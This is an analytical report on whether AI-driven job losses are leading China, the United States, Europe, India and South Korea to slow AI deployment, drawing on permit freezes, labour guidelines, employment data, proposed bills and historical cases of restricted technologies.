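On the evening of 31 March, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan's streets, stranding their passengers. Police blamed a system fault and reported no injuries. Baidu stopped taking bookings in the city the next day. Three government agencies then called in officials from the cities with robotaxis and told them to review safety. On 29 April Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that China had stopped issuing new licences for cars that need no human driver. Companies could keep running their existing fleets but couldn't add cars, begin new trials or enter new cities. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report (*China suspends new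 autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

There is little evidence connecting this suspension to jobs. Bloomberg's sources talked about safety. Bloomberg itself made the link to employment, in background paragraphs that mention the events of 2024 and describe the government as balancing safety and public anger over job losses against its race with American companies. A hundred stalled cars would worry a transport regulator in any country, though the events of 2024 may have made officials quicker to act.

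Later events also fit a safety measure better than an attempt to protect drivers' jobs. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review ended in late June and regulators gradually began issuing permits again in some cities. If officials had mainly wanted to protect drivers, the end of a safety review would have given them little reason to resume issuing permits. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that the driverless-car company Momenta received one of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen. Shenzhen had even loosened its own rules on 25 May, during the suspension, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

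By 3 August Apollo Go was taking passengers again in three districts of Wuhan, the news site ifeng reported. These were outlying areas with simpler roads, according to FintecDaily, which noted a month later that Baidu still hadn't published the cause of the outage. The outskirts are safer for the cars and presumably less valuable to taxi drivers, so the choice of districts could be meant to improve safety or to protect drivers' income.

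### The guidelines of October 2026

In June 2026, the State Council published a five-year "employment-first" plan as part of China's national plan for 2026–2030. Its Chinese text ties jobs to the country's lasting stability and makes avoiding mass unemployment a "bottom line". Huang reports in *China unveils 'employment-first' plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* that the plan also prioritises stable employment in labour-intensive industries. The AI guidelines that the labour ministry had promised are dated 16 October, and the State Council's General Office published them a week later.

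The guidelines contain 18 tasks in six areas, listed in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Most of the tasks promote AI or prepare people to work with it. Officials are to help small firms adopt AI cheaply, define new occupations such as "AI trainer", and direct data-labelling work to poorer inland regions. Another task is to use AI more in settling labour disputes, which could eventually include disputes like Liu's.

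Two of the tasks could slow deployment. In the sixth, the State Council tells officials to put AI first into jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries, they are to be cautious about its scope, intensity and pace, and to minimise the shock to workers. The State Council also encourages firms to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which a company introducing AI on a large scale would warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. It doesn't suggest how long this period should be.

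The seventh task requires officials to assess the risk to employment when they review an AI project that needs approval to enter a market and might eliminate many jobs. Robotaxis would presumably qualify. Government departments must then arrange support for the workers who need new jobs. Officials are to assess all other AI projects as conditions allow.

The wording of the Chinese text shows how much each measure demands:

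| Measure | Who is to act | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Put AI first into hazardous and hard-to-fill jobs | Officials | An instruction with no target |
| Be cautious in labour-intensive industries | Officials | An instruction that sets no limit and doesn't define the industries |
| Assess job risks when reviewing high-impact projects that need market access | Officials | Required, but with no stated consequence if the risk is high |
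| Assess job risks of other projects | Officials | Left to their judgement |
| Give workers notice and help them change jobs | Firms | Encouraged only |
| Pay unemployment benefits in full and on time | Social insurance offices | Required for insured workers who already qualify |

A document of this kind is an order from the cabinet's office to ministries and provincial governments. The State Council attaches no penalties or deadlines, and a court cannot use the document to fine a company. A firm that gives its staff no warning does not violate it, although the ordinary rules on dismissal still apply.

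The plan also provides no new money. Officials can draw on existing loans, investment funds and unemployment insurance, but the State Council doesn't say who would pay a worker during a buffer period. In *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, Zhang and Fan (2026) describe the aim as moving from dealing with layoffs after they happen to preventing some of them. This change would make sense for a government that wants to avoid paying for layoffs.

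The guidelines are also milder than several proposals that Chinese officials had heard. In 2025 Liu Qingfeng, head of the AI company iFlytek, suggested a special insurance scheme for people who lose jobs to AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. The same year, Lü Guoquan of the official trade union federation pointed to foreign examples of stronger measures, such as barring a firm from replacing more than 30% of the workers in any one position and charging a levy of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits. The guidelines' buffer period resembles Liu's grace period, but it is optional and has no set length, and the guidelines include no caps or levies.

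### Why not simply pay the workers?

Xi Jinping has objected to generous welfare for years. Sheehan cites a 2021 speech and a 2022 article in which Xi said China must "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism" and criticised Latin American governments for supporting people who didn't work. Some of Xi's concern is practical, since a government that promises more than it can afford will eventually disappoint people. But Sheehan also sees a harder ideological objection, and doubts that a man who rose through such a ruthless political system is much inclined towards handouts.

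China has compensated displaced workers when the group was small and easy to identify. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to support an estimated 1.3 million coal workers who were losing their jobs, or about 77,000 yuan each, and it expected local governments to contribute similar sums. According to Stephen G., state firms in Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, used the money for early retirement, severance and overdue wages, and nobody reported any petitions. The city also attracted chemical plants that by 2020 employed more people than its mines.

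It would be hard to repeat this for AI. Coal miners worked for known employers in known towns, whereas AI might displace a few clerks in every office. Local governments would have to provide much of the money, but they are deep in debt, and some have struggled to pay their own staff.

Training is the cheaper alternative. The government subsidised more than 11 million training places in 2025, according to the news site Huanqiu. But training helps only if workers can find jobs afterwards, and *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) finds that many Chinese economists doubt there will be enough. State media promote data labelling as a new career, but people on social media describe the work as repetitive and badly paid, and say employers ignore the training certificates. One economist warns that reform of social security could take ten or twenty years. Others fear a spiral well before then,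 in which workers who have lost income spend less and firms cut costs by replacing more workers.

Some prominent economists would go much further than the government. Cai Fang, who heads China's association of labour economists, argued in February 2026 that AI would increasingly replace all human jobs. He wants higher social spending and subsidies for work such as the performing arts, and thinks the government should explore a universal basic income. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a government institute, suggested in Yicai Global that the state regulate job losses that bring no social benefit, a proposal close to Acemoglu's argument against excessive automation.

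Beraja and Zorzi's case for delay is strongest when a government can't or won't pay displaced workers. Sheehan guesses that the Chinese authorities see the dismissal rulings similarly, as temporary friction that will buy time.

### A brake, or friction?

Scanlon sees the measures as a real limit on how fast China can adopt AI. She argues that China's political system may be less able to absorb disruptive automation than people in Washington assume, because the leadership has promised both rapid adoption and stable employment and can't always deliver both. She wrote this in May 2026, and the October guidelines partly support her. Farquharson notes that no high-level body had previously called so clearly for slower adoption.

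He nevertheless thinks the policy strongly favours diffusion, with some extra time for retraining, and this reading fits the evidence better. AI Plus remains in force, and the October guidelines tell officials to carry it out. Chongqing's AI plan of July 2026 repeats the 90% target for 2030 and aims for a local AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. A mayor with numerical targets for AI and only a general instruction to be careful will probably prioritise the targets. According to official figures, more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan were already using AI by the end of 2025.

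In some labour-intensive industries, slowing automation may also involve little sacrifice, because some firms already have their own reasons to hold back. A Chinese clothing manufacturer told Nikkei Asia that his automated equipment stood idle because it was expensive to start up and his experienced workers made better clothes.

The state's treatment of AI microdramas, which are very short video serials, shows how officials can change policy without giving up on a technology. Local authorities subsidised AI-made serials, and state media praised them for creating jobs. The market then became oversupplied and audiences complained, and the state recently began supporting human actors. Farquharson compares this to how China handles overcapacity in other industries and doesn't see it as a retreat from AI.

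The restrictions are most likely to matter in businesses like robotaxis, where a company needs a licence, the workers who lose out are easy to see, and anger spreads quickly online. Scanlon's two examples, taxis and food delivery, both fit. A clerk whose contract isn't renewed has no comparable way to attract attention. But the government still wants robotaxis. On 26 October, three days after the guidelines came out, the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). Officials may have approved the licence before the guidelines appeared, so it doesn't show how they will use the new risk assessments. A licence refused because of those assessments would be much better evidence that the government is slowing the technology.

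All of these measures concern deployment. None of the 18 tasks would restrict the training of more capable models or the military use of AI, and one is for universities to expand AI courses at an exceptional pace.

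## The United States, Europe and India face AI job losses, 2023–2026

In the United States, AI seems to be reducing hiring more than causing layoffs. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects firms to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. American politicians are therefore arguing over job losses that are hard to see and that AI may not have caused.

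### What the American job figures can prove

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million expected from the 2005–2019 growth trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that firms never hired the missing workers.

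The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the gap of 1.5 million is an estimate based on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. AI can't easily explain the start of the decline in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and few firms had reorganised any work around it.

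Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for AI's effect more directly, in payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Most of the difference came from reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

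The gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and allow for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The economists describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI was the cause.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national household survey and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, and the survey then counts her as employed. A household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a small effect.

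The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts employers announce. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million Americans in an ordinary month, so the cuts blamed on AI are less than 1% of all layoffs and dismissals.

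The count also rises unevenly. It had already reached 112,713 by the end of July (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). In November, employers attributed 28% of 75,321 cuts to AI, or about 21,000 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). That leaves fewer than 9,000 for August through October. Some announcements cover cuts planned over several years. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

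Challenger's figures record the reasons employers give, as Human Resources Director points out, and an employer may prefer to cite AI rather than admit to weak sales. The figures also leave out jobs that firms never filled. Announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% in 2026, but this does not rule out a serious problem, because more than half of the fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. The American data are good evidence that young people find it harder to enter some office jobs, but weak evidence of how much of this AI has caused.

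### Laws to count the losses

The response with the most support from both parties is to collect better data. In 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Under the bill, firms and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about any layoffs that AI had caused. A House version followed in June 2026. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act has three Republican and two Democratic sponsors in the Senate. It would add questions on AI to federal surveys, track how workers move between affected jobs, and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

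Three states have moved faster by changing their rules on layoff notices. A 1988 federal law, the WARN Act, requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. This is much like the "unemployment buffer period" in China's October guidelines, except that it is compulsory and applies whatever the reason for the layoffs. In 2025 New York's labour department began asking employers whether AI was involved. Connecticut has required employers to address the question since October 2026. California's law, SB 951, takes effect in July 2027 and will also require the state to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology.

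New York's experience isn't encouraging. In the year after the change, no employer filed a notice that cited AI, although Challenger counted more than 54,000 AI-related cuts nationwide in 2025, some of them presumably in New York. Companies may benefit from telling investors that they are automating, but they gain nothing by reporting it on a government form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, thinks the question will remain a formality until the state explains what counts and whether employers must answer.

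Even honest answers would miss most of what the payroll study found, because firms don't send a notice when they decide not to hire. The PREPARE Act's surveys could capture some of this. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, suggested going further by adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. Officials could then see which occupations were shrinking without having to ask anyone for the reasons.

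### Bills to pay for displacement

Democrats in Congress have proposed several ways to support displaced workers. Details of the three main bills come from Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026), Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) and Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

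| Bill | Source of money | What workers would get | Support when introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (October 2026) | A separate bill taxing data centres | 52 weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5%, extra pay while retraining, and an allowance for people outside the normal system | Three Democratic co-sponsors |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund (September 2026) | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits", with $30 billion from the Treasury to start | Benefits of at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks, and paid routes into work that depends on people | No co-sponsors |
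| Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act (August 2026) | A tax on large AI companies | Publicly funded jobs in housing, infrastructure and care | Two Democratic co-sponsors |

All three were still only bills in December 2026. Wyden's needs approval from a Senate committee that Republicans control.

The trigger in Wyden's bill is an unemployment rate of 8.5%, which the United States has reached only in or after severe recessions, in 1975, the early 1980s, 2009–11 and 2020. With unemployment at 4% and a labour force of about 170 million, some 7.7 million more people would have to be out of work to reach that rate. Even if each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs had meant one more unemployed person, the rate would still be below 5%.

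Other parts of the bill suit the present situation better. A "jobseeker's allowance" would help people who don't qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance, which may include young people who have never had a steady job. Transition Wages would pay people displaced by technology for up to 26 more weeks while they retrain. Someone would have to decide whether a particular worker lost her job to technology, a problem already seen with New York's layoff notices.

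Of the three, Casar's bill comes closest to slowing AI. It would tax either the tokens (small units of text that a model processes) that an AI company sells or the company's AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates start at 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue when unemployment is 5% or lower, and rise with unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Casar says the tax would save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage that companies now get from automating.

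At its starting rates, the tax would hardly do that. If a company spends $10,000 a year on AI to do the work of a clerk who cost it $60,000, a 3% tax adds $300, and the company still saves $49,700. Higher rates could make a difference, but the rate depends on total unemployment, so it would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would go much further. It would take a one-time 50% stake in the large AI companies and use the returns to pay dividends to the public and fund health care, education and housing. It also had no co-sponsors by late September. If it passed, American voters would have a direct interest in AI companies' profits, which might make them less willing to slow the technology down. Kelly's fund also depends on AI firms making high profits, so it would create a similar but weaker interest.

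Some economists prefer creating work to paying compensation. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to spend the gains from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Two House members, one from each party, have proposed a much smaller measure, a tax credit of up to $2,500 per employee a year for firms that train their staff to use AI. Like Kelly's and Sanders's bills, the credit would let firms decide how fast to deploy AI.

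### Dockworkers, lorry drivers and taxis

The clearest American example of delaying technology to protect jobs is a private contract. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas. They returned after three days with a promise of a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides put off negotiating automation until January 2025. The previous contract had ruled out fully automated equipment, and the union wanted to stop semi-automated cranes too.

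Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union in December 2024. He wrote that the money automation saved did not come close to justifying the harm it did to American workers. The employers settled in January 2025, and almost 99% of union members who voted approved the contract in February. The contract keeps the ban on full automation until September 2030 and lets employers introduce some other new equipment if they also guarantee jobs.

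Pacific dockworkers had given up their restrictive rules in 1960 in exchange for pensions and job guarantees, but the Atlantic union won a large pay rise and kept its ban. It could do so because a port can't easily move, though shippers and their customers pay for any delay. Most of the disputed machinery was conventional automation, not AI, so the contract is better evidence of what a strong union can block than of American policy on AI.

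Lorry drivers had less success in California. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a trained person in any self-driving vehicle weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that state regulators already had the power they needed, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. Supporters spoke mostly about safety, but the 2023 bill was also openly meant to protect jobs, since it ordered a report on how the vehicles affected employment in transport.

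In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Transport unions and taxi drivers opposed the plan, and she dropped it in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Companies needed a change in the law to begin service, so the state could keep them out by doing nothing.

California's action against Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, looks different. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every city, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*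 (2026).

All the evidence suggests that the department imposed the ban for safety reasons, not to protect union members, even if unions welcome it. The department cited similar incidents in May and said it would lift the ban once Waymo had fixed the problem. It still let the cars operate on city streets, where they compete most directly with taxi drivers.

### Data centres and frontier models

Local opposition to data centres has probably held up more AI investment than any labour law. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to its expected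 water and power use.

These objections would remain even if AI created jobs for everyone. Construction unions often support data centres because their members build them, but some national politicians are targeting the projects to address job losses. Sanders has cited the threat to workers as one reason for a national moratorium on new data centres. Wyden's bill would tax the operators of data centres, which voters already dislike for other reasons, and remove several of their tax breaks to help pay for assistance to unemployed workers.

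Laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, have mostly focused on safety rather than jobs. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit replacing workers. A federal bill that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the same month would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems before developers could release them. The bill mainly addresses loss of control of AI and its use as a weapon, but it also lists serious damage to labour markets as a possible harm. If Congress passed it, officials could in theory treat mass unemployment as a reason to keep a model off the market. It hasn't passed, and no American regulator has blocked a model for that reason.

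### Voters and the race with China

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% wanted to develop it as fast as possible. The question was about safety and didn't measure how many people would give up cheaper goods or services to save somebody else's job. Most respondents also thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

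Nearly 80% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll in October 2026 called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important. But only 27% told Gallup in August that they worried technology would soon make their own job obsolete, Roll Call reports. Many people evidently worry more about other workers than about themselves. Politicians can therefore win approval for helping the unemployed more easily than they can organise people who expect to lose their jobs.

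AI was visible in the 2026 midterm elections mostly through political spending. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supported safeguards. The two groups disagreed mainly about regulating AI developers. Democrats hadn't agreed on a plan for AI's economic effects by late September, and voters had other worries, including annual inflation of 3.6%.

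The Democrats' win in November doesn't show that voters want to slow AI, but worker-support bills should get more attention in 2027. President Trump can veto such bills until January 2029, and his administration holds that the United States must not delay. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, describes a contest for global dominance. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold back American companies in their race with foreign adversaries.

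Not all Republicans accept that conclusion. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Under Trump's own order, his proposed national standard shouldn't override state rules on data-centre infrastructure, so the standard wouldn't restrict the local opposition that has delayed the most investment.

The China argument is strongest for the development of new models, where a delay in California could help a laboratory in Hangzhou. It is much weaker for dock cranes and taxis, because Chinese firms cannot unload American ships or drive American passengers from China. Trump seemed to recognise this difference when he backed the dockworkers, although the reason he gave was that foreign shipping companies should hire Americans. Robotaxis are a partial exception, because American and Chinese companies compete to sell the service abroad,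 and experience at home helps them.

### Works councils and dismissal rules in Europe

European governments haven't set out to slow AI to protect jobs either. In October 2025 the European Commission published a strategy, Apply AI, to encourage firms and public bodies to adopt AI faster. But many European countries have older labour laws that slow deployment without mentioning AI.

Germany's works councils are among the strongest. Employees in all but the smallest companies can elect one, and an employer needs its agreement before introducing any technical system that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance. That covers most software with individual log-ins. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, which can take months. The council can't normally forbid a system just because it would eliminate jobs, but it can use its power over monitoring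 to bargain for retraining or a promise of no dismissals.

The Hamburg ChatGPT case of January 2024 shows the limits of that power. A manufacturer had let its staff use ChatGPT and issued guidelines on how to do so. The works council asked the labour court to stop this because the council hadn't consented. The court refused because staff used ChatGPT in a web browser with their own accounts, so the employer couldn't monitor them. It also found that the guidelines covered how staff did their work, which an employer may decide alone.

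The decision left casual use of AI outside the works council's control but did little to weaken the council's power over larger projects. If the company had bought its own AI system and given each employee a log-in, the council would very probably have had a say. A firm would usually introduce AI that way on a scale that could replace staff.

Dismissal rules also make it harder to replace workers with AI. In Chinese rulings on AI layoffs, an employer's decision to automate didn't justify ending a contract. German courts generally accept that decision as grounds for dismissal, but the employer must show that the job no longer exists and that it has no other suitable vacancy. It must also weigh age, length of service, family obligations and disability when choosing whom to dismiss. A company might therefore have to keep the older staff it wanted to replace and dismiss the younger staff it had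 hired to work with AI.

Large employers often pay people to leave instead. SAP's 2.2 billion euros for about 8,000 positions in 2024 comes to roughly 275,000 euros each. SAP later widened the programme to as many as 10,000 positions, but it ended 2024 with slightly more employees than a year earlier because it was also hiring people with other skills. German law made reorganising around AI expensive for SAP but didn't prevent it. A smaller company with less cash might have waited for people to retire.

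These rules protect people who already have jobs. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the American payroll data suggest, a German firm can stop recruiting graduates and avoid having to dismiss anyone or negotiate a redundancy package. Strict protection for existing staff could even shift more of the job losses onto young people. Denmark, which protects workers' incomes more than their jobs, is better placed to avoid this.

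European regulators have also restricted AI for reasons other than job losses. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for software that ranks job applicants or evaluates staff. The requirements are meant to prevent discrimination and protect workers' rights, and the Act doesn't limit how many workers an employer may replace. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of these requirements to reduce the burden on business.

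### India's drivers and programmers

India's road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, has been unusually direct about blocking a technology to save jobs. He said in 2017 that India wouldn't allow driverless cars, and in December 2023 he repeated that he would never let them in because they would put so many drivers out of work.

Little formal policy backs Gadkari's statements. India has no law banning driverless cars, but its motor vehicle law is written for licensed human drivers, and Parliament has not created a system for approving commercial driverless services. A 2019 amendment lets the government exempt vehicles used for research and innovation. Gadkari can therefore keep robotaxis out by not writing new rules, much as New York's legislators have done. Chaotic traffic and drivers' low wages would make India a difficult market anyway, so his refusal has probably cost companies little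 so far.

The government takes almost the opposite approach to office work. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles. The month before, NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, warned that employment in technology services and customer support could fall from between 7.5 and 8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031 if India didn't adapt. It recommended adapting through a national programme to train people for AI work, rather than by slowing adoption. It thought the programme could create up to 4 million jobs in five years.

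Foreign competition helps explain the difference. Indian drivers serve local passengers, but much of the country's software industry sells to customers in America and Europe. If India restricted AI in its outsourcing firms, those customers could buy the AI directly or hire a competitor in another country.

India's government had a chance to intervene in July 2025, when Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest software company, said it would cut about 12,000 jobs. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch, not AI. Labour officials summoned the company after an employees' group complained, but the company went ahead with the cuts, and its workforce shrank by nearly 20,000 between the end of June and the end of September.

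India has also loosened its restrictions on layoffs. Factories, mines and plantations with at least 100 workers used to need government permission to lay people off. New labour codes that took effect in November 2025 raised the threshold to 300 workers and required employers to pay 15 days' wages into a retraining fund for each worker they lay off. The permission rule never covered most software staff, but the change suggests that the government cares more about helping firms grow than about preserving particular jobs. Gadkari's position on driverless cars is the exception, and it concerns a technology that Indian companies can't yet sell on a large scale.

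### Hyundai's robots

South Korea already uses more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, so workers there are arguing about the next generation of robots. In January 2026 Hyundai announced that it would use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in car production from 2028. Hyundai's union replied that not one robot would enter a plant without an agreement between labour and management.

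President Lee Jae Myung, a former factory worker whom many union members had supported, didn't offer to block the robots. He compared the resistance with machine-breaking during the industrial revolution and said society would have to adapt to a change it couldn't avoid. But two months later, a new law gave Korean unions more scope to bargain and strike over management decisions that affect working conditions. Korean workers may therefore be able to delay the robots through collective bargaining, as American dockworkers delayed automated cranes.

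The union's power is limited by geography. Hyundai plans to use the robots first at its new plant in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no members.

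## Would job losses make the major powers slow AI? Forecasts from 2026

Hyundai's union may delay humanoid robots in Korean car plants, but it can't stop Boston Dynamics from designing better ones. A forecast about whether job losses will slow AI therefore has to specify what would slow down. A government could:

- add friction in selected occupations, by making AI slower or more expensive to use in work such as driving taxis
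- limit deployment across the economy, with a national rule that restrains firms in most industries from replacing workers
- slow frontier development, by stopping or restricting the training of more capable models
- slow military use.

### Where displaced workers have influence

Robotaxis are easy to restrict because the drivers they threaten are visible and officials can withhold licences. Passengers lose a little from the delay and rarely organise against it. A limit on AI deployment across the economy would have far more opponents, since it would raise costs for hospitals, banks and exporters.

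Halting frontier development would require governments to police only a few laboratories, but it would save only the jobs that later models would have taken. It wouldn't help a clerk who had already lost her job, because her old employer could keep using the models it had.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, give a rough idea of how many jobs a halt in AI progress could save. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put US employment in 2035 at 2.2% below its 2025 level, but 0.7% above that level if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. With about 160 million jobs in the country, the difference is nearly 5 million. The comparison is only approximate, because AI might stagnate for reasons that also affect employment, such as a collapse in investment. Even if a halt saved that many jobs, it would win few grateful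 voters, because nobody could identify the workers whose jobs it had saved.

Military AI puts few civilians out of work, so displaced workers have little reason to oppose it. McGuire argues in *The Coming AI Backlash* (Council on Foreign Relations) that Americans won't accept their military losing its technological edge. He cites operations in Iran, where AI cut the time needed to identify targets from hours or days to seconds, according to an American commander.

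### What the historical cases suggest

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and check how often the outcome occurred. This table codes twelve cases. "External threat" means the danger that a rival would gain from that delay. For example, Soviet leaders feared the United States, but the United States gained almost nothing when they kept photocopiers locked up.

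| Case | Main fear | External threat | Compensation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon looms in German lands, to 1765 | Lost work | Trade only | None known | Bans, which gave way |
| Ottoman printing in Arabic script, to 1727 | Disputed | None clear | None known | Probable restriction for generations |
| Guns in Tokugawa villages | Unrest | Weak until 1853 | None known | Long-lasting controls |
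| English textile machines, 1769–1812 | Unrest | Trade only | Poor relief | Permission, backed by troops |
| English threshing machines, 1830 | Unrest | None | Poor relief | Permission, backed by troops |
| Spinning machines in Troyes, 1789 | Unrest | Trade only | None known | Ban, with little investment until about 1800 |
| Austrian steam railways, 1830s | Loss of power | Military, but distant | None known | Delay of about five years |
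| Japan's conscript army, 1870s | Samurai revolt | Military | Bonds | Adoption, then a failed revolt |
| Guangdong silk factories, 1881 | Unrest | Trade only | Cheap machines from one manufacturer | Brief ban |
| German cigar machines, 1933–58 | Lost work | Trade only | Payments to owners at the end | 25 years of restriction |
| Indian small-firm rules, 1967–2015 | Lost work | Trade only | Little | 48 years of restriction |
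| Soviet photocopiers, to 1989 | Loss of power | None | None | Over 30 years of restriction |

Governments restricted the technology in nine of these cases. Most of the long restrictions involved technologies that rivals couldn't easily turn into a military advantage. Japan, which faced a military threat in the 1870s, adopted the new army despite the risk of revolt. Every restriction covered a particular product or industry. Governments therefore seem likely to slow the use of AI in some occupations, but these cases include no precedent for halting a whole field of research to save jobs.

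Nine out of twelve is not a usable base rate, however, because famous cases exaggerate how common bans were. A list of every new technology, including those that governments allowed, such as the typewriter and the steam hammer, would give a rate close to zero. Some of the facts are also disputed. For example, nobody has found the text of an early Ottoman ban. Anyone coding the table already knows how each case ended, and so may be inclined to see a threat wherever a ruler gave way. And in all three cases where the government went ahead, it used both compensation and soldiers, so the table can't show which mattered.

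The earlier technologies also spread more slowly than AI. German authorities argued about the ribbon loom for more than a century, and it could take most of a weaver's life to reach his town. Faster change gives workers less time to retrain or retire, which should increase the pressure on governments, but it also gives opponents less time to organise before firms come to depend on the technology.

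South Korea's recent experience may be a better guide to what friction would look like. In 2018 the government cut its tax credit for automation by large firms from 7% to 3%. The affected industries then installed fewer industrial robots, according to ITIF (2026), a think tank that opposes robot taxes. South Korea did not ban robots or tax them directly, and it still leads the world in using them.

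### Three views of job loss

How much pressure governments face depends on how many jobs AI takes. In *The AI Labor Debate* (Carnegie Endowment, April 2026), Tawil sorts experts into the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

Alarmed forecasters expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. On this view, governments would need some mix of slower adoption in selected areas, new kinds of work and redistribution.

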